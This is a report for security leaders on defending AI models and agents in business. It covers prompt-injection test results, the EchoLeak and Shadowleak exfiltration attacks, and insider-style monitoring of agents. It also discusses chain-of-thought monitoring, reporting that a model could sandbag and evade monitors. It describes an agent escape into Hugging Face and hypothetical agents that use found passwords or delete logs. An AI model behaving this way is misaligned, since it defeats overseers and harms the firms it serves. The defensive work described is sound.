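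Tests support his view so far, although the models are improving quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in invented scenarios such as an assistant checking a user's email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. Participants succeeded against every model, including in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition. The organisers call these rates an upper bound because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, the concealment rule lowered the rates by excluding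 attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but hinted at it in its reply.

The competition held a round as late as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes newer figures from a Gray Swan benchmark in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. These results come from Anthropic's own safety report.

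A CISO should be careful with such numbers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used only very strong attacks. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. An attacker who can email a company for free can easily make a hundred attempts. Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found low rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Buyers also can't always compare suppliers. According to a VentureBeat table, Anthropic published tests for four kinds of use with Opus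 4.8, OpenAI for one with GPT-5.5, and Google for none with Gemini 3.

Most published defences have also been tested only against a fixed list of attacks. Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep changing the attack until something works, have defeated many published defences, including some whose inventors had reported that no attack succeeded. Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader commented on his post that this may be true only of current designs, which take in everything as a single stream of tokens.

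The more promising defences are outside the model, in ordinary software that checks each action before the agent takes it. *LivePI* (2026) describes tests of an agent that could reach email, firewall settings and a cryptocurrency wallet. Seven custom rules, combined with some standard ones, cut the success rate of the researchers' attacks to 0%, with little loss of performance on 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers wrote the rules for the same environment in which they reran their own attacks, so the 0% figure may overstate how well the rules would work elsewhere.

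Such checks can reduce an agent's usefulness more than this suggests. *CapLite* (2026) has a component that compares the details of each proposed action with what the user asked for. When the researchers removed it, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, but the agents, which ran on small models, also completed more of their ordinary tasks. With the component in place, they completed only 25.6%, which was 5.6 percentage points lower, so it prevented nearly a fifth of the work they could otherwise do.

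### From a list of attacks to work for the SOC

A SOC can't watch for "attacks on AI" in general. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do and how to detect it, has long helped analysts with ordinary break-ins, and Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register attacks on models there too. MITRE ATLAS now does this job as a separate catalogue, which covers a model's life from the collection of its data to its daily use. A security team picks a technique from ATLAS, checks which of the company's models it could affect, and works out which record would show it. For the bank, with suggestions from IBM and David C, the result might look like this:

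| Attack | Record to collect | Possible reason for an alert | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Sources of training data, and changes to labels | The share of payments labelled honest jumps | Stop retraining and go back to an earlier dataset |
| Crafted inputs | Each payment with its score | Many similar payments score just below the limit | Send similar payments to a person |
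| Copying through the interface | Queries by account | Linked accounts send systematic queries | Slow the accounts down |
| Tampered file | The hash each time a server loads the model | The hash differs from the approved one | Load the last approved copy |
| Prompt injection | Prompts, outputs and uses of tools | Several tool calls fail after the agent opens an outside document | Disconnect the agent's tools |

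Failed tool calls are a useful signal because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. Most of the other signals are weak. For example, a change in the mix of payments could indicate a poisoning campaign, but the mix also changes every December because of Christmas. A first-tier analyst can't tell the difference, so the rota needs a data scientist who can. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that a company test its own systems with the attacks it fears and check that each leaves a trace in the logs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points to tools that automate some of this testing, such as Microsoft's Counterfit.

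ATLAS is most useful to people who monitor a system, while the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software flaws, are more useful to those who build or buy one. One OWASP list covers applications that use language models and ranks prompt injection first, and another covers agents. For each entry, a reviewer can ask what in the design would prevent the problem or limit the damage. To test the bank's assistant for prompt injection, someone could hide text in a help article telling the assistant to freeze a card, then check whether it does. For an agent, the reviewer would ask what an attacker could do with each of its tools.

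### The reply: limit what the model can reach

People who would extend the existing programme can accept nearly all of this. IBM itself wants to extend the SOC, not replace it, and once the bank has the records in the table, the alerts go through the same triage as any others. The main reply from those who would extend the programme is that if nobody can make a model reliable, the company should assume it will misbehave and limit what it can reach, as security teams have done with people and programs for decades.

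David C gives much the same advice. He passes on a rule that software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online exchange: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers should have no access that the bank wouldn't give a stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

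Hu and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about poisoning. The agent has to run a command to do harm, whatever the trigger, so they recommend isolating it, giving it the least privilege it needs, and having a person confirm risky actions. This is the best point in the reply's favour, because a limit on access works equally well against an injected instruction, a poisoned model and a tampered file, and the company doesn't have to know which it is facing.

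The limits make an agent less useful. A customer who asks an assistant to deal with her email wants it to act on what the emails say, and Willison and Bista's rule would mostly prevent that. People also won't think to write the rule unless they know that a model is confusable, and David C finds that even experienced web developers often misunderstand this.

The reply is weakest where the model's answer is what the attacker wants. The fraud filter has almost no access to anything and can only pass or block a payment, but a pass is all the gang needs. Someone copying a model through its interface likewise uses only the answers that the company sells them. Against these attacks, the bank needs staff who understand the model and a check that doesn't depend on it. For example, it could hold any unusually large payment until the customer confirms it, whatever the score. This would limit what the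 gang can take from each card without the bank first having to find out how the gang fooled the filter.

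## The view that AI agents should be watched like insiders

A company that limits an agent's access still has to leave it enough to do its job. Suppose the pump manufacturer from the phishing case gives part of the clerk's work to an AI agent. The agent reads suppliers' emails, compares their invoices with the purchase orders, and prepares payments for a colleague to release. It holds credentials for the mail service and the purchasing software, and it reads text from strangers all day. It may also pursue a legitimate task by forbidden means. If a manager tells it to clear the backlog by Friday, it might find an administrator's password in a shared folder and use it to unlock invoices held for a check.

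Companies already employ people with this kind of access. A database administrator has to open customers' records to repair the database, and an access rule can't distinguish repair from theft. So her employer gives her an account in her own name, records what she does, and investigates if she copies a million records on a Sunday. Security staff call a person who misuses legitimate access an insider threat. Many of them now want to treat agents as they treat privileged employees, which would make the SOC part of AI oversight. An agent arguably needs closer watching than the administrator, because a stranger can redirect it with an email and it works much faster than she does.

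*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, uses the same comparison. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody receives an alert, and the audit log looks legitimate because the agent did everything under its own trusted name. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

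IANS, a security research and advisory firm, came to the same view after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies "treat AI agents like privileged insiders" and plan for agents that do harm without malicious intent.

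### Identity and access

The agent first needs its own account, as the bank's assistant did. Letting it use the clerk's account is quicker, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, describes this as a common pattern and "a bad idea in all contexts".

The account should also show whom the agent was working for. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI hardware company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that companies need to distinguish what a person did directly, what an agent did on a person's behalf, and what an agent did alone within preset limits. He warned that this information can get lost when one agent passes a request to another.

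If an agent uses a static key, anyone who has the key can use it until somebody cancels it, and NIST points out that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A credential that expires after 15 minutes and opens only the purchasing software is much less useful to a thief. The purchasing software should also check the agent's permission at every action. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a permission the company has since withdrawn.

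Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk, because a clerk's job description is a fair guide to what she needs, while an agent chooses its own route to a goal. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

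As a partial answer, Bansal proposes giving the agent only the authority its task requires, instead of all the user's permissions. The invoice agent could have access to one supplier's orders only while it processes one invoice. The company could start with too little access and widen it when the log shows the agent failing at legitimate work. Asking the clerk to approve each extra request is less promising, because people who see many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

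NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten password or a software flaw and gain more access than anyone gave it. This is the main reason to keep watching an agent after limiting it.

### From the log to the off switch

The six agencies want operators to record far more than an agent's inputs and outputs. TechInformed reports that the list includes user prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, along with any change to the agent's identity or privileges. A log entry for the invoice agent might identify the agent, the manager who set the task, the email the agent had just read, the tool it called, the records it opened and the address it sent the result to.

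The agent must not be able to change this record. In another of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A copy of the logs on a system the agent can't reach would survive.

Software uses the record to work out a baseline of normal behaviour. The invoice agent might open about 40 invoices a day, all during working hours, and never touch the payroll. If it opens 4,000 one day, or reads a salary for the first time, the software measures how far this departs from the baseline. Security teams have monitored employees' accounts this way for years.

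Some behaviour looks suspicious only when an analyst sees several sessions together. If one run of an agent tries a locked folder, fails and moves on, that means little, but if 200 runs try the same folder in one night, something is wrong. A human insider is usually one person with one account, whereas a company may run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. IANS therefore recommends keeping all the logs in one place and comparing runs, especially for shared credentials and repeated probing.

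The company then has to decide when odd behaviour becomes an incident. IANS suggests setting thresholds in advance for unauthorised access, network scanning, use of credentials, attempts to get round controls, and persistence (arranging to keep access for later). Some behaviour should raise an alert the first time it happens, such as the invoice agent signing in with an administrator's password. Other behaviour is a matter of degree, such as opening 60 invoices instead of 40, and the threshold for it will need adjusting after the first busy month.

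Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. Cancelling its credentials may not be enough, because the agent may have started other agents to do part of the work, other services may still rely on an old permission, and payments it has already prepared may be waiting for release. The SOC should try the full shutdown procedure on an ordinary working day, time it, and check that the clerk can take over. IANS wants the company to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. Bansal adds that a sudden change to a live system can do more damage than the original problem, so the engineers who know what depends on the agent should help write the procedure.

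### What an analyst can judge

A SOC analyst is well placed to judge what an AI agent accesses, how much data it handles and where it sends that data. She can see that the agent opened a folder it had no reason to open, read a hundred times more records than usual, or sent a file to an unknown address. She needs no special knowledge of AI to do this, and only a little knowledge of invoices.

She can't tell whether the agent was right to accept an invoice for £300 more than the order, but the clerk may know that the supplier always adds delivery. If the agent begins to accept wrong invoices after its provider replaces the model, a model specialist would have to run the same invoices through both versions to find out why. One reader of NIST's blog post objected, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Most alerts about permissions, volume and destination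 have the same limitation. If the agent processed a forged invoice for an ordinary amount in the ordinary way, the SOC would see nothing unusual.

The SOC needs to know whom to call about each agent. The inventory should name someone who understands its work and someone who understands the model, and both should be reachable when the agent runs. For example, an agent that processes invoices overnight is a problem if the only person who can judge its decisions starts work at nine.

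### Eighteen malicious prompts in 1.8 million

Watching agents is also difficult because attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents receive 1.8 million prompts a day, of which 18 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would catch about 16 malicious prompts a day and raise about 1,800 false alarms.

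The detector catches about 16 of the 18 attacks, but it also flags about 1,800 of the nearly 1.8 million harmless prompts, or 0.1%. Less than 1% of its alerts are therefore real attacks. At ten minutes an alert, the SOC would need 38 people working eight-hour shifts every day to read them all, and most of those people would soon stop reading carefully.

A better catch rate barely helps, since even a perfect detector would find only two more attacks. The false-alarm rate matters far more.

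| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 16 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| 0.0008% | 14 | 16 | 53% |

To keep the total near 30 alerts a day, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.0008% of harmless prompts, or one in 125,000, which is less than a hundredth of the original rate.

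One way to reduce false alarms is to require two signals before raising an alert. If two detectors, each as good as the first, made their mistakes independently, they would both flag about two harmless prompts a day and 14 or 15 of the 18 attacks. In practice their mistakes overlap. For example, an auditor's midnight request to an agent for a year's invoices would trigger both a detector that counts records and one that checks the time.

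### Salesforce's figures

Salesforce, which sells business software, has reported figures very close to those in the example. Its Agentforce platform lets customers build their own agents. In their March 2026 talk to AI security practitioners, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how their team at Salesforce reduced about 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation, without reading customers' prompts. The fullest write-up of the talk, made from a transcript, adds that the system covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 different agents a day.

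The system keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, and combines them. A session that is unusual for the user, who may have just changed jobs, gets a lower score if it is normal for the agent and the organisation. The system uses simple measurements, such as how many times the agent queries the database in a session, how much of the data it opens, and how rarely agents access the fields it reads. The team also tried scoring the complexity of each query, expecting thieves to write complicated ones, but dropped this score because the agents write the queries themselves, so complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent.

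These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Salesforce has reached the false-alarm rate in the example. The system scores sessions, each of which may contain several prompts. If each session had ten prompts, there would be 180,000 sessions a day, and the SOC could stay near 30 alerts with a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%. That is ten times the rate in the example, so the target is easier to meet. The number of alerts is also partly a choice. According to the write-up, the team adjusts the detector to produce the volume it wants, as any SOC with a fixed number of analysts must.

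Above all, a small number of alerts doesn't show how many attacks were missed. A program that picked 30 sessions at random every day would produce the same ratio of prompts to alerts and catch almost no attacks. Neither written account of the talk gives a rate of missed attacks or the number of alerts that turned out to be real. The figures come from Salesforce, which sells the platform.

Planting attacks and counting how many the detector catches is more practical than reading a random sample of the unflagged prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 is malicious, an analyst would have to read about 100,000 of them to expect to find one. Salesforce was preparing an exercise with planted attacks, with its own staff playing the attackers. The result would cover only the attacks they think of, but it would be more informative than the number of alerts.

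The system was also slow. At the time of the talk, it ran in batches, and alerts came 12 to 24 hours after the event. Salesforce planned to score sessions as they happened and automatically stop the most extreme ones, once the detector had passed the exercise.

### Do agents have habits?

A baseline is useful only if behaviour is fairly stable, and critics doubt that an agent's behaviour is. A new model or a change to its instructions can suddenly alter how an agent works. Many agents exist only for the length of a task, and *Agent Observability*, an online guide for security practitioners, notes that these agents lack the lasting identity that behaviour analysis was designed for. Booth and colleagues haven't settled whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task.

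Those who favour baselines can reply that the company should build one for each role. Every copy of the invoice agent does the same job, so a copy that exists for four minutes can be compared with thousands of earlier ones. Salesforce's team found that adding baselines for agents produced substantially fewer false alarms than using baselines for users alone, because an agent's work is narrower and more predictable than a person's.

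But customers build Agentforce agents for particular jobs, which makes their normal behaviour easier to learn. An assistant that books a manager's travel on Monday and rewrites her budget on Tuesday has much less of a pattern. Even with narrow agents, Salesforce expects about 14 days of noisy alerts while the detector learns what is normal for a new agent. If every update restarted that period, a company that updated its agents monthly would get noisy alerts nearly half the time. For general assistants, a SOC probably does better with fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an agent uses someone else's credentials.

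Attributing actions to a particular agent or user is also still difficult. Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which one had caused it, and the security team had to ask the engineers to add this. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, a later talk about a trial with more than 30 behavioural measurements, Huang (2026) still listed gaps in the logs and uncertain attribution among the difficulties.

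### Private prompts and expensive logs

People tell an AI assistant things they wouldn't email to the security team. A manager may ask it to draft a dismissal letter, and an employee may ask how much sick leave she can take for depression. A company that stores every prompt is watching its staff as well as its agents, and the stored prompts contain secrets that a thief would want.

Salesforce avoids much of this by monitoring what agents do without reading customers' prompts. That is a good default, but investigators may see that an agent opened the wrong records without learning who or what told it to. A company could instead store prompts separately from other logs, delete them after a few weeks, and let analysts open only those connected with an alert, and only with a second person's approval. It should tell employees about the arrangement before it starts. Some will still object, and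 some will turn to unapproved chatbots.

Logging is also expensive. *Agent Observability* repeats a claim from Miggo that agents produce 10 to 20 times as many log entries as people do in the same period. Miggo sells monitoring for agents, so the figure needs checking, but if it is right, 50 agents would log as much as 500 to 1,000 employees. The SIEM only has to hold the few fields that its rules use, and the rest can go into cheaper storage for investigators. Salesforce's team cut its detector's retraining time by two-thirds by using one table of data instead of joining several.

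Having a second model read everything the first one does costs even more. OpenAI does this for all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". A pump manufacturer can't match that, but it can follow the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In July the Directorate (2026) also recommended starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and access. By that standard, preparing payments is a poor first job for an agent.

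### The limits of chain-of-thought monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's reasoning text for signs of unwanted behaviour, usually with another model. Employers have no equivalent for human insiders. If the invoice agent writes in its reasoning that it will use the password it found, a monitor could stop it before it signs in.

This works only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that its newest model, Astra, is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its own reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI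 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, and it may well be right. But if the flags depended partly on the reasoning text, some of the difference could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

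The reasoning of later models may be harder to follow. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its design, a looped Transformer. They feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

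A SOC loses less from this than an AI laboratory because its evidence on access, volume and destination comes mainly from the mail service, the purchasing software and the network, which keep their own records regardless of what the agent writes. A company that rents its model may see only a summary of the reasoning anyway. An analyst has good reason to investigate if that summary mentions an administrator's password, but even if it describes a routine invoice check, she should still find out why the agent opened the payroll.

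## The view that controls belong inside the business process

An auditor reviewing the pump manufacturer's invoice agent would probably start with the payment and work backwards. The company can lose money when the bank sends a payment, lose data when a file leaves the network, or suffer harm when a customer acts on a wrong answer. Those who favour business-process controls want the strongest check at the point where the loss would happen. They argue that such a check works whether the cause is a thief, a tampered model or an honest error, and that nobody has to identify the cause first.

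Deloitte's briefing for CISOs, *The AI Impact on Cyber Risk*, calls for controls that "travel with the workflow", because employees now do much of their work in chat tools, agents and rented software. Controls on the company's own machines and network cover only part of this work.

Agents also remove checks that nobody wrote down. Chief information and finance officers told Deloitte that their workflows had been designed for human judgement and a human pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI breaks the old security playbook*. A clerk entering a supplier's new bank details may notice that a Sheffield toolmaker has apparently moved its account abroad. No procedure told her to look, so nobody thinks to give the agent that check. In the same Deloitte survey, only 11% of organisations had agents in production and 38% were running pilots, so most still have time to write such checks down.

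### One invoice, three causes

Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent update suppliers' records as well as prepare payments. The toolmaker sends an invoice for a £400,000 milling machine. The agent reads it, changes the bank account in the toolmaker's record to one that doesn't belong to the toolmaker, and prepares the payment.

This could have happened in three ways:

- (a) A thief signed in with a clerk's stolen password and told the agent to update the account.
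- (b) Someone hid an instruction in the invoice, and the agent followed it because a language model can't reliably separate its owner's instructions from text in a document.
- (c) There was no attacker. The invoice also named the haulage firm that delivered the machine, and the agent copied that firm's account number by mistake.

In all three cases the purchasing software shows a genuine order, a delivered machine, the right amount and a changed account.

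| Control | (a) Stolen login | (b) Hidden instruction | (c) Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | May keep the thief out | Works only if the agent can't change bank details | Works only if the agent can't change bank details |
| SOC alert | Likely if the sign-in looks odd | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Payment limit | Holds the payment, but doesn't reveal the wrong account | Holds the payment, but doesn't reveal the wrong account | Holds the payment, but doesn't reveal the wrong account |
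| Call to a known number | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Stops the payment |
| Second approver | Works if she checks the account independently | Works if she checks the account independently | Works if she checks the account independently |

Access control and the SOC work best against the thief, because the thief has to sign in from somewhere. In the other two cases, the agent uses its own account to do its own job. The company could still let the agent propose a change of bank details and have an employee make the change. This arrangement is both least privilege and a business-process control.

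A limit of £10,000 on what the agent can pay on its own would catch the £400,000 payment in every case. But a thief who knows the limit can ask for 41 payments of about £9,800, so the limit should also apply to the total paid to each supplier and to any recently changed account.

The call works in every column because the toolmaker knows its own account number. An employee has to make it, using a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. If the agent can also update telephone numbers, the employee may ring the thief, who will confirm the new account. The call therefore depends on access control, and the company should keep the number where neither the agent nor the clerk's login can change it. These conclusions are based on how the call works, not on a measured success rate.

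The company also can't tell from the call which of the three things happened. A thief would still be in the clerk's account, a hidden instruction might be in 40 other invoices, and an innocent error might recur with every delivery. Whoever makes the call should therefore report a refused change to the SOC as an alert. It would be a better alert than most because the supplier has already confirmed that something is wrong.

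### Where cyber risk and AI risk overlap

The same invoice can be used to sort the risks a company already manages from those that came with the agent.

| Source of the problem | How it could change the account | Ordinary cyber risk? | AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A thief gives the agent orders under the clerk's name | Yes | Yes |
| Access | The agent can edit records that it only needs to read | Yes | Yes |
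| Suppliers | An intruder at the agent's provider steals its key | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Someone alters the invoice before the agent reads it | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong output without intrusion | The agent copies the haulage firm's account | No | Yes |
| Changed behaviour after a model update | A new version starts to treat small print as payment details | No | Yes |
| Variable answers | The agent reads an invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday | No | Yes |

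The existing security programme has owners, tools and records for the first four rows, but very little for the last three, because those failures don't involve a break-in. Ordinary software usually makes the same mistake every time, so testers can find it. But if an agent misreads one invoice in 100 at random, a test with 20 invoices will miss the problem about four times in five. At 20,000 invoices a year, the company could expect about 200 errors.

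An update is also hard to catch because the provider decides when it happens. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from an American body that specialises in internal control, includes the case of a legal team that used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The vendor updated its text-recognition software, and accuracy fell. The team's quarterly monitoring flagged the fall, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But because it checked only once a quarter, it could have relied on bad readings for nearly three months before then.

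### Arup

In early 2024, fraudsters stole about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm, without breaking into its systems. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. The finance chief and other colleagues he saw on a video call were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local accounts, and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

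Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the deepfake fraud against the firm "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. A SOC would have had almost nothing to detect, because a real employee made the payments from his own account.

The employee checked with headquarters only after the money had gone. Calling the finance chief's number in the company directory before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) lists calls to pre-verified numbers among its best practices, along with agreed "safe words" for sensitive conversations.

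Requiring a second approver might not have stopped the fraud. Tech Monitor reported that Baron Chan, a senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police, described a subtle peer pressure from a call that seemed to be full of senior people. A colleague invited to the same call would have seen the same faces. The second approver needs to be someone the requester didn't choose, with an independent way of checking the request. A cap on the total sent to new accounts would also have helped. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, so even a generous cap could have stopped most of them.

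### EchoLeak

Unlike a payment, a transfer of data may have no obvious point at which someone can stop it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email that read like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could draw on that email, collect confidential details from other material, and put them into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to load an image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

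Several safeguards failed in turn. A filter meant to spot injected instructions missed the email, and another that removed outside links didn't recognise this link's format. The list of approved websites should have blocked the request, but it included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from an AI product in real use, although only researchers are known to have done this.

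In one of COSO's cases, a company's assistant put confidential plans into draft emails, so the company required a person to review every draft before it was sent outside. Such a review would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the answer was appearing on the screen, before anybody could review it. A more useful rule would keep email from strangers out of any answer that draws on confidential files. Reddy and Gujral recommend a separation of this kind and accept that the assistant would then ignore some relevant information. A customer can ask for such a rule, but Microsoft's engineers have to build it. In the meantime, the customer can decide which files Copilot may read.

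A similar attack, Shadowleak, worked on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have had no record of it in its logs. Neither an approver nor a SOC at the company would have been much use against the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relied on a token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password.

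Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. They later reached Drift's cloud systems, took customers' tokens and targeted more than 700 organisations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August and believe the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys left in the records. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

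Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, published a detailed timeline. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent hours studying it on the 14th, and counted the support cases on the 16th. The next day, the intruder copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of this from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

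The thieves did not have to mislead Drift's model, so the theft belongs in the identity and supplier rows of the overlap table. The process checks that mattered were in purchasing and administration. Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left its token active, intending to retire it by the end of August. If it had cancelled the token in July, the thieves would have got nothing from Zscaler. Zscaler's security questionnaire also failed as a check, because Salesloft had passed it. Zscaler's CISO guessed that Salesloft had passed hundreds of others.

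Okta, which sells identity software, kept the thieves out. They tried a stolen token, but Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). This is access control rather than a business-process check, but Okta also had a rule, in place since late 2023, that required a short list of security controls for all its critical online software suppliers, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Okta is describing its own success, and it admits that many suppliers don't offer address restrictions and that setting them up can take weeks when they do.

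A hold on bulk exports might also have worked. A website chat tool has little reason to copy all of a company's support cases, so Salesforce's customers could reasonably want someone to approve such a request first. An alert alone would have come too late for Cloudflare, because no analyst could have investigated it in three minutes.

### What COSO and the auditors ask for

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its general framework for internal control dates from 2013, and it released guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance applies the framework's five components to eight things AI can do, such as extracting data or processing transactions. The components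 are the control environment (who is responsible, and what behaviour the company expects), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

COSO tells companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. For the invoice agent, the advice would come to something like this:

- The agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the payment breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it.
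- Whoever can change the agent's settings can't also approve its output.
- Changing the threshold requires more than one person's approval, and someone samples the results afterwards.
- The company keeps versions of the agent's instructions and can go back to an earlier one.
- Someone retests the agent when its provider changes the model, preferably before the new version handles real invoices.

COSO warns elsewhere that generative AI can be confidently wrong, which is a problem for the first item. A confidence threshold will catch a smudged scan but may miss a hidden instruction, because the agent can be quite certain that the invoice contains an instruction to change the account. For bank details, sending every change to a person is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

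A company listed in the United States still has financial reporting duties under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when an agent does the work. If the £400,000 goes to the wrong account, the company's accounts will also be wrong, because the ledger will show the toolmaker as paid when the company probably still owes it the money.

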